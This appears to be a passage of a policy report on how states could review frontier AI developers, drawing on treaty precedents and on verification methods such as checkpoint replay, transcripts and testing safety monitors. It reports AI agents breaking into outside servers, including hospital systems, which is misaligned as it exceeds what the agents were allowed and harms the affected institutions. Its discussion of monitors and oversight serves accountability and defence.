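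- A state can report itself if it has made an honest effort to comply and failed.

Governments very rarely, if ever, accuse each other. Legal scholars usually describe the first route as unused, and there appears to be no official count of submissions. The committee's July 2026 agenda listed about 20 countries, and none of their cases seems to have begun with another state's complaint. Most came from the figures that countries report each year or from their failure to report them.

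A right to complain would therefore do little for B on its own. The Montreal committee has cases to review because nearly every country reports how much of each chemical it makes and uses, and the secretariat can compare those figures with an agreed limit. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes two easy cases. Zambia appeared to have exceeded its limit for refrigerant gases, but it had counted some mixtures twice, and the committee closed the case. Israel itself reported that it had exceeded its 2024 limit for another group of chemicals. It had used 4.33 tonnes, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.60. It explained that its military and hospitals had needed the chemicals during the war, submitted a plan, and used 0.47 tonnes in 2025.

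Under the procedure, the committee must seek "an amicable solution", and much of what it offers is assistance. It exchanges information with the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to switch to safer chemicals. The Fund approved projects worth more than $111 million at one recent meeting. If assistance fails, the parties can issue cautions and, as a last resort, suspend some of a state's rights under the treaty.

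The parties took that last step for the first time in November 2025, against North Korea. They had found in 2020 that it was exceeding its limits and had welcomed its plan to return to compliance by 2023. North Korea missed its targets in 2021 and 2023 and was still over the limit in 2024, despite repeated cautions, so the parties suspended trade with it in the chemicals concerned. The suspension came five years after the finding, and there was little trade to suspend, since no party had reported exporting those chemicals to North Korea after 2021. North Korea replied that UN sanctions had blocked the aid its plan depended on. In July 2026, the committee was looking for a reliable way to contact North Korean officials and considering an online workshop.

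The committee also has almost no way to check what a state tells it. It can gather information in a country only at that country's invitation, and a secretariat official told the July meeting that, as far as he knew, it had never gathered information this way. The lack of checks may be tolerable for chemicals, because exporting and importing countries both report their trade and the secretariat can compare the two sets of figures. The same comparison is not possible for a developer's internal safety tests, because no second country keeps a record of them.

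Technical assistance would also be less useful for AI, because the states with the largest developers are rich and would not comply in order to receive it. It could still help state C, which hosts a foreign company's data centre but has few people who understand what happens inside it. The committee would have to rely on publicity and pressure to influence the richest origin states.

A dispute over one seat can stop such a committee from meeting. In November 2025, the parties could not agree on a nominee from Eastern Europe. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) reports that the ten-member committee was then unable to meet until an extraordinary meeting settled its membership in July 2026, and that the parties narrowly avoided an unprecedented vote. An AI treaty could prevent this by keeping outgoing members in place until the parties elect their successors.

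### Facilitative committees and peer review

The Paris Agreement on climate change has a compliance committee, which Article 15 requires to be "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive". Its 12 members are experts who serve in their personal capacity. A state can bring its own difficulties to the committee but cannot bring a case against another state. The committee opens a case itself if a state fails to submit a climate plan or a mandatory report, but it needs a state's consent to examine significant and persistent inconsistencies in that state's reports.

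The committee does not judge whether a climate plan is ambitious enough. An equivalent for AI could usefully establish that A had failed to file its annual report on frontier developers, but it could not tell B whether A's safety rules were adequate. B also could not bring the hospital incident before it. A would find this model easy to accept, and a treaty might start with it if the alternative were no committee.

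The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, relies on peer review. Each party writes a report on how it keeps its civil nuclear plants safe. The other parties send written questions about the report and discuss it at review meetings, which are held at least every three years. The convention has no compliance committee or penalties, and the discussions are confidential. States may be more candid as a result, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government gave a good answer.

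Article 17 of the Convention would suit B quite well. It requires a state planning a nuclear plant to consult neighbouring parties that the plant is likely to affect and, on request, to give them enough information to assess for themselves how it would affect their territory. B could use a similar clause to have its own experts examine a model's risks to its hospitals. The three-year peer review cycle is less promising, because a meeting would mostly discuss systems that developers had already replaced. Peer review might still work for things that change slowly, such as whether A has a competent regulator and whether developers must report incidents to it.

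### Applying the Espoo procedure to a training run

Suppose states A and B have joined an AI treaty modelled on Espoo. A developer in A plans a three-month training run in which agents will practise tasks on the live internet. Under the treaty, the two states would go through four steps: checking whether the run is on a list of covered activities, giving notice, consulting and, if they disagree, holding an inquiry.

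The Espoo list works because a nuclear power station is easy to recognise. An AI list could not rely on computing thresholds alone, so it should also name risky practices, such as giving agents in training access to the live internet or releasing the weights of a highly capable model.

Such a list would soon be out of date. Under the *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents*, another UNECE treaty, any of the states concerned can ask an inquiry commission for advice if they disagree about whether an activity counts as hazardous, unless they agree on another method. B could use a similar clause to bring an unlisted practice within the treaty.

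Espoo's notice rules are harder to apply to AI. A must notify B no later than it informs its own public, but developers often say nothing about a training run until it is over, so this deadline would come too late. The procedure also depends on an authority in A having to approve the project, which gives B a chance to comment before the decision. But some states, such as the United States, have no national licensing system for training runs. Developers would also have good reasons to object to detailed notices, since the date and size of a run would reveal information about their plans to competitors, and the location could help spies or saboteurs.

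States could deal with much of this by requiring notice for each class of run. Once a year, the developer would tell A's government what kinds of run it planned. For agents with internet access, it would describe what they could do online, how staff would monitor them, how long it would keep the records, and whom a foreign government could call to have a run stopped. A would pass this to the treaty's secretariat, leaving out sites, dates and details of the model's design. The developer could then start any run that fitted the description, and would need to file a new notice only before going beyond it, for example by removing a restriction on what the agents could do.

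This would also make a waiting period more acceptable. The six-month standstill in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* would be unworkable if it applied to every run, but a developer could plan around a wait of perhaps two months once a year. However, B would learn less, because it would know that a company in A trains agents on the live internet but not when.

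Consultation under Espoo is manageable because geography limits the number of affected states. Ukraine had to deal mainly with Romania, which lies across the river. An agent on the internet can reach a server in any country, so the secretariat would have to hold one consultation, open to every party, on each class notice. A state could have separate talks with A if it showed that it was particularly exposed, for instance because its logs recorded an earlier intrusion or its hospitals depended on the developer's services.

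Espoo consultations cover alternatives to a project, including not going ahead. Talks about a training run could do the same, and some of the alternatives would cost much less than moving a canal. The agents could practise on stored copies of websites. The developer could block them from government and health systems, or require a person to approve any attempt to run commands on someone else's server. B's officials might know which of their systems were old and fragile, something the developer could not easily find out by itself.

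If A insisted that the run was safe, B could ask for an inquiry, but Espoo's timetable would be too slow. A three-month run could start and finish while A was still refusing to appoint an expert. If the inquiry took as long as the one on the Bystroe Canal, the developer might have replaced the model before the inquiry ended.

A standing roster of experts would remove most of the delay. The parties could choose about 30 in advance and check them for conflicts of interest and, where necessary, security clearance. When B made a request, the secretariat would pick three from outside A and B within two days, and the three would have three weeks to report. Neither state would appoint its own expert, which governments might dislike, but A could no longer gain six months by staying away.

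The experts would also need a narrower question than the one used under Espoo. The canal experts could work from measurements of the river and its wildlife, but no one can reliably predict what a half-trained model will do. B should ask whether the agents can reach computers outside the developer's network, what prevents them from breaking into those computers, and how soon the developer would notice a break-in. The experts could answer from network settings, monitoring records and a few tests. They could do much of this in a secure room, without learning where the data centre is.

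Even a quick opinion would not stop the run if it were only advice. The treaty could require the developer to disconnect the agents from the internet for up to three weeks while the experts worked. The rest of the training could continue, so this is a much smaller demand than halting work on a reactor. To prevent abuse, the treaty would need a limit on requests or a voting filter like those for inspections. The procedure would no longer be purely consensual, but without this power B would hold a favourable report while the work continued, as Romania did.

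Article 7 of Espoo could suit AI better than an inquiry before the run. It lets the states agree to monitor a project after its completion, and requires them to consult if the monitoring gives reasonable grounds to think that the project is causing significant harm across the border. Experts can learn far more from an existing model than from a plan for one. If class notices required such monitoring after each large run, A would have to explain what its developer's agents had done, and B could ask for changes before the next run began.

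## Confrontational review: challenge inspections, complaints and courts

If A refuses to consult, or its developer keeps the model running after experts have sided with B, B needs a procedure that works against A's will. Existing treaties offer short-notice inspections, formal complaints and litigation. States have rarely used them, and in most cases where they did, the accused state kept control of the evidence.

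### How a challenge inspection would run

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for inspecting an unwilling state. Suppose a similar treaty covered AI, B had named one of A's data centres, and the Executive Council had not stopped the request. The chemical treaty's Verification Annex, in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lays down what would follow. The OPCW's Director-General would choose a small team from a list of specially designated inspectors, none of them citizens of A or B. A would learn the location at least 12 hours before the team arrived. For a site that A had never declared, the deadlines would then be:

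| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the team arrives in A | A starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | A accepts the boundary that B has drawn around the site, or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The team reaches the site |
| 108 hours after arrival | A lets the team inside |
| 84 hours after entry | The team leaves, unless A agrees to a longer stay |
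| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | A sees the draft final report and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report |

Most of the delay before entry is time for the two sides to negotiate the boundary. A can reject B's line, but its own proposal must enclose the whole area that B named. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, A's boundary becomes final, though A must still give access to the area B asked for. While waiting to enter, the inspectors can work in a 50-metre strip outside the boundary, where they may take air and soil samples and inspect departing vehicles, but not people or private cars.

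With the minimum notice, A could have five days between learning of the inspection and admitting the inspectors. A chemical plant would struggle to remove every trace of a nerve agent in that time, and inspectors at the gate might notice lorries taking material away. An AI developer could delete its logs in minutes or copy a model to another data centre over the network. For AI, an immediate duty to preserve records would therefore matter more than how quickly the inspectors arrived.

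Once inside, the team would negotiate with A over what it could see under managed access, the rules that let A protect unrelated secrets. If A withheld something, it would have to make every reasonable effort to answer B's concern in another way. B could send an observer, who could make recommendations to the team and stay in touch with B's embassy. A could refuse the observer, but the final report would have to record the refusal.

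The inspectors report facts and assess how well A cooperated. The Chemical Weapons Convention then requires the Executive Council to consider whether a breach occurred. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the text is vague about who makes the final decision, but infers from the voting rules that the Council can. A finding of breach needs a two-thirds majority of all Council members, or 28 of 41. B could open an inspection with very little support, but 14 members could prevent a finding against A by abstaining. If the Council found a breach and A ignored its demands, the full membership could restrict A's rights under the treaty or, in grave cases, take the matter to the United Nations.

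### Why no state has asked for one

The Convention took effect in 1997, but no state had requested a challenge inspection by the time Trapp wrote in 2019, and there appears to be no record of one since. States have often suspected each other of violations. For example, the United States accused Iran of running a chemical weapons programme but did not request an inspection, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at the US base in Guantanamo Bay.

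One explanation is that states fear retaliation. A state that demands entry to a rival's military site can expect a similar demand in return, or may lose trade or aid. Another explanation is that their evidence is weak. If the inspectors find nothing in 84 hours, the accused state will call this proof of its innocence, and the Council will consider whether the accuser abused its rights. Intelligence agencies may also object because the request has to name the site and explain the suspicion, which can expose an informant or reveal what satellites can detect.

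The Convention also offers less confrontational options, starting with the ten-day request for clarification. If B makes that request through the Council and finds the answer inadequate, the Director-General can form a group of experts to examine the available information. If B still has doubts 60 days after its request, it can ask for a special session of all members. A government that can get an answer this way has less reason to risk a public accusation.

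Syria's case helps to separate these explanations. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under threat of military strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The Executive Council told the OPCW's staff to inspect any site that a member state linked to Syria's weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered it unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council could not block such an inspection. But according to Trapp, no state used this procedure, even though new reports of chemical attacks emerged in 2014. The Council's power to block requests therefore cannot be the main reason states make none. Trapp suggests that governments feared the political risk, and that a failed investigation could have damaged the formal procedures.

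The Director-General instead set up two missions with Syria's consent, one to investigate reported attacks and one to check whether Syria had declared all its weapons. This allowed inspectors to start work, but the member states had not negotiated the missions' terms of reference. The missions depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and both governments criticized the findings on a reported chlorine attack in Douma in 2018.

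Establishing who was responsible was even harder. In 2015, the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW body to identify the perpetrators. It blamed Syrian forces for some of the attacks, and Russia repeatedly vetoed resolutions to extend its mandate. In June 2018, the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to give the task to the organisation's own staff. These investigators also blamed Syrian forces, and in April 2021, more than seven years after Ghouta, the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

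A challenge inspection might have been useful in April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after the Douma attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three states should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one of the targets. Inspectors could have checked that site first. But the strikes were partly meant to punish the attack, which an inspection could not have done.

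After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked OPCW staff to confirm the chemical's identity, which they could do in Britain without Russia's permission. B could likewise invite international experts to examine its own hospital servers. The experts could not find out what the developer knew, but A would find it harder to dismiss their report than one from B's government.

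An unused right to inspect may still deter cheating, though this is almost impossible to test. Disuse also has a practical drawback. Trapp notes a long-standing concern about whether the OPCW's routine inspection system would work in this kind of investigation.

### What followed North Korea's refusal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a special inspection when the information a state provides is not enough to verify its nuclear material. The agency makes the request itself, so no other government has to accuse the state. It appears to have used this power only twice.

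In 1992, Romania's new government invited IAEA inspectors, who found that the communist regime had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported this to the Security Council only for information, because the government responsible had fallen and its successor was cooperating. Syria's new authorities also welcomed OPCW teams after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Inspectors benefit when a new government has no reason to protect the old one, but B cannot plan on a change of government in A.

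North Korea was a much harder case. It claimed to have separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the IAEA's samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. In February 1993, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked to inspect both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites. The United States let the agency's Board see the photographs, and the Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

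On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. In May, the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994, the two countries agreed to freeze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The agreement postponed full inspection until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but it collapsed before then. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

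The request partly succeeded. North Korea's refusal turned a technical discrepancy into a formal finding within two months, and the pressure that followed helped produce a freeze of about eight years. But the special inspection never took place, and the treaty let North Korea leave on three months' notice. A state that signed an AI treaty with the same clause could refuse an inspection, give notice and be free of its obligations by the end of a three-month training run. An AI treaty would need a longer notice period and a rule that a withdrawing state must still answer for what happened while it was a member.

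### Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. Article V commits members to consult each other about problems, and they later agreed that any member could call a formal consultative meeting. Under Article VI, a member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Members have called two of these consultative meetings over alleged breaches, both times accusing the United States.

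Cuba called the first such meeting in 1997. It claimed that a US government crop-spraying aircraft had released *Thrips palmi*, a crop-damaging insect, over the country in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make the aircraft visible to a nearby Cuban airliner. The members met in Geneva in August 1997 and asked the British chairman, Ian Soutar, to examine the evidence with several other diplomats. A dozen states submitted comments, and most saw no link between the flight and the insects. In December, Soutar reported that the group could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed.

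Russia called the second meeting in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It accused the United States and Ukraine of carrying out military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American funding. Both denied this and said the laboratories worked on public and animal health. The members met in August and September but could not agree on a conclusion.

In October, Russia became the first state to use Article VI, proposing that all 15 Security Council members form a commission to investigate its claims. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed without a veto. But one permanent member's vote against would have defeated it even if the ten abstaining members had supported it.

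A complaint can have propaganda value even when it fails. Russia had made these accusations since the first weeks of the war, and UN disarmament officials had told the Security Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. The formal procedures still gave Russia new meetings and official documents in which to repeat its claims. They also gave Ukraine and the United States a chance to answer in detail, and few governments supported Russia afterwards. Neither meeting could provide a finding by an independent body that had examined the laboratories or the aircraft's records.

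A government that wanted to embarrass a rival's leading developer could abuse an AI complaints procedure in a similar way. It would help to have scientists examine the accuser's evidence before the diplomats met, and to publish their assessment. Even then, B could not expect the Security Council to order a review of the United States or China, where most leading developers are, because both are permanent members with a veto.

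### Flight MH17 and the limits of courts

A complaint can go further if it reaches a body where no state has a veto. On 17 July 2014, a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. A year later, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to set up a criminal tribunal. Australia and the Netherlands, which had lost many citizens, eventually turned to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Article 84 lets a state ask the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, to decide a dispute about the treaty that negotiation has failed to settle.

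Australia and the Netherlands brought their case to the ICAO Council in March 2022, arguing that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia argued that the Council had no jurisdiction, but the Council rejected that argument in March 2023. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, but the Council continued without it and upheld the claims in May 2025. This was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. Under the Convention, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the Court rules.

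Russia had accepted Article 84 when it joined the Convention, so it could not stop the case by objecting or walking out. B would benefit from a similar clause in an AI treaty. However, the Council took more than three years to decide the case. Its members are 36 governments, represented by diplomats and aviation officials who need not be judges.

The MH17 case also began with far more evidence than B is likely to have. Investigators from five countries had spent years examining missile parts, intercepted calls and photographs, much of it from Ukraine or the internet. A Dutch court convicted three men in November 2022. In the hospital case, a court or council could interpret the developer's records, but someone would first have to obtain them.

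The International Court of Justice can hear B's case against A only if A has consented. A can consent by making a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, joining a treaty that sends disputes to it, or agreeing to submit the particular case. Neither the United States nor China currently accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. Even where the Court has jurisdiction, it relies largely on the parties for evidence. It can ask A for documents and formally note a refusal, but it cannot search a data centre.

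A full case usually takes years, so B might ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the disputed rights until the Court gives its judgment. B would have to show that the Court appears to have jurisdiction, that its claimed rights are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The Court can act quickly. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine filed its case, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia ignored the order.

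B would struggle to get an order to shut down a model unless it could show that more damage was imminent. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court refused to halt construction because Argentina had not shown this kind of urgency. B might do better to ask for an order that A preserve the developer's records. In January 2020, the Court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence in the case The Gambia had brought against it. A similar order would place little burden on A and might save the logs that a later review needed.

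### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published a detailed plan for confrontational review in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

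It would limit training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban would already have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models.

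Each country would have to move almost all of its AI chips into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Owners could keep small groups of chips elsewhere, each with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret project that stayed within this limit would be very slow. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

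A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would approve training methods, track chips and receive reports. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would appoint the agency's head and could veto its decisions. Much of the information would come from national intelligence services. Countries would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers. The agency would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China.

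Any member could request a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council could propose one. If the Council approved, the country would have 24 hours to open the site, much less than the chemical treaty allows. Both the requesting and the inspected state would have to accept the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

### What an outside state could demand

If B joined this treaty without a seat on the Executive Council, it could question another member's compliance. That member would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was inadequate, B could ask for the Council's help and request a challenge inspection. This process is faster than anything B could demand under Espoo, and B would not need to show that it had suffered harm.

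But the Council could approve an inspection only by consensus, and the draft has no rule that excludes a member accused of a breach. If B suspected an American developer, the United States could block the inspection on its own, as China could for a Chinese developer. An AI treaty would be of little use to B unless it barred the accused state from voting, as the chemical treaty does. But the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, and the plan cannot work without them.

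The draft treaty is also too narrow for B's problem. Damage to hospitals by an agent might not breach the treaty if it involved no banned training or research. Members could go on using existing models, so a version adopted in late 2026 might allow the kinds of agents that had broken into other people's systems that summer. Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that once developers have trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm in ordinary use, governments will have to control its use as well as its training.

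B could make no demands under the treaty if it stayed outside. Members would deny it large groups of AI chips, and could take "Protective Actions" against it if they had credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members would agree not to retaliate against each other for such actions, but B would have made no such promise. The draft justifies the strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many governments would not accept that a training run is an armed attack.

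### Objections to the draft

The plan rests on the claims that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that it may arrive soon. Experts disagree about both. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. This implies that most respondents put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues answer that even 10% is far more risk than society accepts from nuclear power. A government that thought the chance was one in a thousand could still support inspections, but would find it harder to justify giving up decades of progress in general-purpose AI.

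The limits on computing power would also weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and would then need no approval. They therefore propose to ban much of the research behind such improvements and to check compliance through interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations and whistleblowers. The ban follows from their aim, but it would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few researchers can test an idea on ordinary computers. It would also give governments new powers to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think a private company in control of superintelligence would be more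 dangerous.

Leaving would be harder than under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips before it left. On paper, this would prevent a country from leaving with its capabilities intact, as North Korea did, but it is hard to see who could make a nuclear power comply. A US administration that opposes limits on AI would be unlikely to agree to such a clause.

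Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist and propose to build up to it in stages. Some early steps are modest, such as hotlines between the American and Chinese governments. The two countries' planned channel for reporting AI incidents is similar. These steps are much easier to accept than the full treaty, but they would not give B a right to inspect anything.

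## What reviewers of frontier AI would need to see

Once reviewers have permission to start, they need to know what evidence to ask for, which depends on the question they are trying to answer. Electricity records can help show that a developer trained a very large model, but not whether anyone was monitoring what the model did. Country B would probably want to know whether a training run exceeded an agreed limit, whether the developer had the required safeguards in place, whether its model caused the hospital failures, and whether the model on sale is the one that outside experts tested.

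### Did a training run exceed a limit?

Suppose states A and B have agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without approval. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer in A has 100,000 chips, and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

- Together, the chips perform 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds.
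- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run reaches the limit after about 29 days.

A run this large leaves records in several places, some of them outside the developer's control. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts continuously and use about 97 gigawatt-hours in the 29 days.

| Record | Who has it | What it would show about this run |
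|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and serial numbers | Manufacturers, distributors and customs | The developer bought about 100,000 chips |
| Electricity metering | The grid operator and the data centre's owner | The site drew about 140 megawatts for 29 days |
| Inspection of the site | The reviewers themselves | How many chips of each type the building held that day |
| Job logs | The developer | Which chips worked on which run, and for how long |
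| Saved weights, code and data | The developer | Whether the declared training produces the declared model |

Outside records, such as power and sales records, are the hardest for a developer to alter but also the least precise. If the same chips had each sustained only 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would have totaled 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit, and the electricity bill might have been much the same. These records can therefore show that a run might have broken the limit, but in a close case reviewers would need the developer's own logs.

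They could check those logs against the size of the model. For many language models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁶ operations. If the developer declared half that total for such a model, it would need to explain the difference.

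Reviewers can also repeat parts of the run. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, during training. The reviewers choose a stretch of the run, load the checkpoint from the start of that stretch, rerun the training with the recorded code and data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Chips produce small numerical differences, so both sides have to agree beforehand how close the match must be.

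Reviewers may need to repeat only a small sample of the training. Suppose the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints, about one every four minutes, and its account is false for 5% of the stretches between them. If reviewers repeat 60 stretches at random, their chance of missing every false one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. This would take 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 17 days on 1,000 similar chips. However, both sides would have to trust those chips. Baker and colleagues also list reliable tests for misleading code and data among the unsolved research problems. Even if the results matched, the developer could have done other computing that it never declared.

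### What works now and what needs years of work

Two studies from 2025 examined how far one state could verify another's compliance with AI rules. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for running tests on confidential material. The study rated detecting and responding to AI emergencies only a "maybe", even after five years.

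Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, for example that developers could train a model across many small sites and that intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work. This makes their optimism about the next few years more credible, but it is still a forecast about hardware that states have not yet installed.

In a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The human layers could give some assurance with little preparation, but the technical ones will probably not be reliable against a determined state until engineers have made substantial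 progress. Some chips already have suitable security features, but A might have to replace others. The monitoring devices could work with existing chips, but engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of them.

If B sent reviewers to A this year, they would therefore rely mainly on documents and interviews. This may limit them less than it seems, because both studies cover governments determined to hide a violation, while B may be dealing with a developer that made a mistake and kept ordinary business records of it.

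### Were the required safeguards in place?

Reviewers can learn very little about safeguards from computing records. During the 29-day run, the chips would draw almost the same power whether the agents practised on the live internet or on stored copies of websites, and whether or not staff read the alerts. Baker and colleagues point out that even if reviewers can prove that a run stayed below a limit, someone still has to work out whether the limit makes anyone safer.

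Reviewers should start with the exact wording of the rule and the date it applied. If the rule required a person to approve every command an agent ran on an outside server, reviewers could ask for the network settings in force that day, the approval log and the monitoring system's alerts. They could then compare the approvals with the agent's transcript, the step-by-step record of its instructions, actions and results. A command with no matching approval would show that the control had failed, however good the written policy was.

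Computer records made during an incident deserve more trust than a memo written afterward, though reviewers would still need to know who could edit the records. Reviewers would also need interviews, because a log may show that someone switched off an alert but not why. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also wanted access to the company's internal messages.

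Interviews are easy to arrange and have many precedents, but Baker and colleagues caution that their value depends on how well people can lie. Honest employees may also be afraid to talk. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, one of whom had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the company was justified, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell a reviewer. Private interviews and a rule protecting staff who answer a reviewer's questions would help.

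Reviewers could test the safeguards directly by giving the monitoring system examples of bad behaviour and counting how many it catches. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test a monitor. But to learn whether a monitor would have caught an agent in June, reviewers testing it in November would need the June version, which the developer may not have kept.

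### Did this model cause the incident?

Here B has its own server logs, and the developer's transcripts should show the same events. In the Medicare case, the agent created a small test file on the Australian server. If the developer's transcript contained a command creating a file with the same name at the same time, the match would be strong evidence, because neither side could easily have produced it alone.

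Reviewers would then want to know why the agent did it. METR published a proposal in July 2026 on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, investigators would read transcripts, question staff and look for anything in the model's training that could have led it to act this way. The training matters to B because it could help show whether the next model is likely to do the same.

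Reviewers could also give the model the same task in a sealed copy of the original environment. If it breaks in again, that supports B's case. If it does not, the result may mean little, because a model can respond differently each time. If a model tries to break in during 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no attempt in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reviewers would need about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

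Time and staff may limit reviewers more than access does. The Hugging Face investigators first had two days on site and eventually six, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details. In a dispute between states, A could reasonably challenge a finding that no person had checked, so the reviewers should trace at least the decisive steps by hand.

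B would have to open its own records too. The agent might have entered the scheduling system a day before an unrelated software update broke it. To distinguish the agent's effects from the update's, reviewers would need the hospitals' maintenance records, backups and staff accounts. B may be embarrassed by how old or badly protected these show its systems were.

### Is the deployed model the one that was evaluated?

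A good test result is not much use to B if the developer changed the model afterwards. This problem goes back at least to GPT-4, which METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the evaluators' view that they could not reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities without experiments on the final version.

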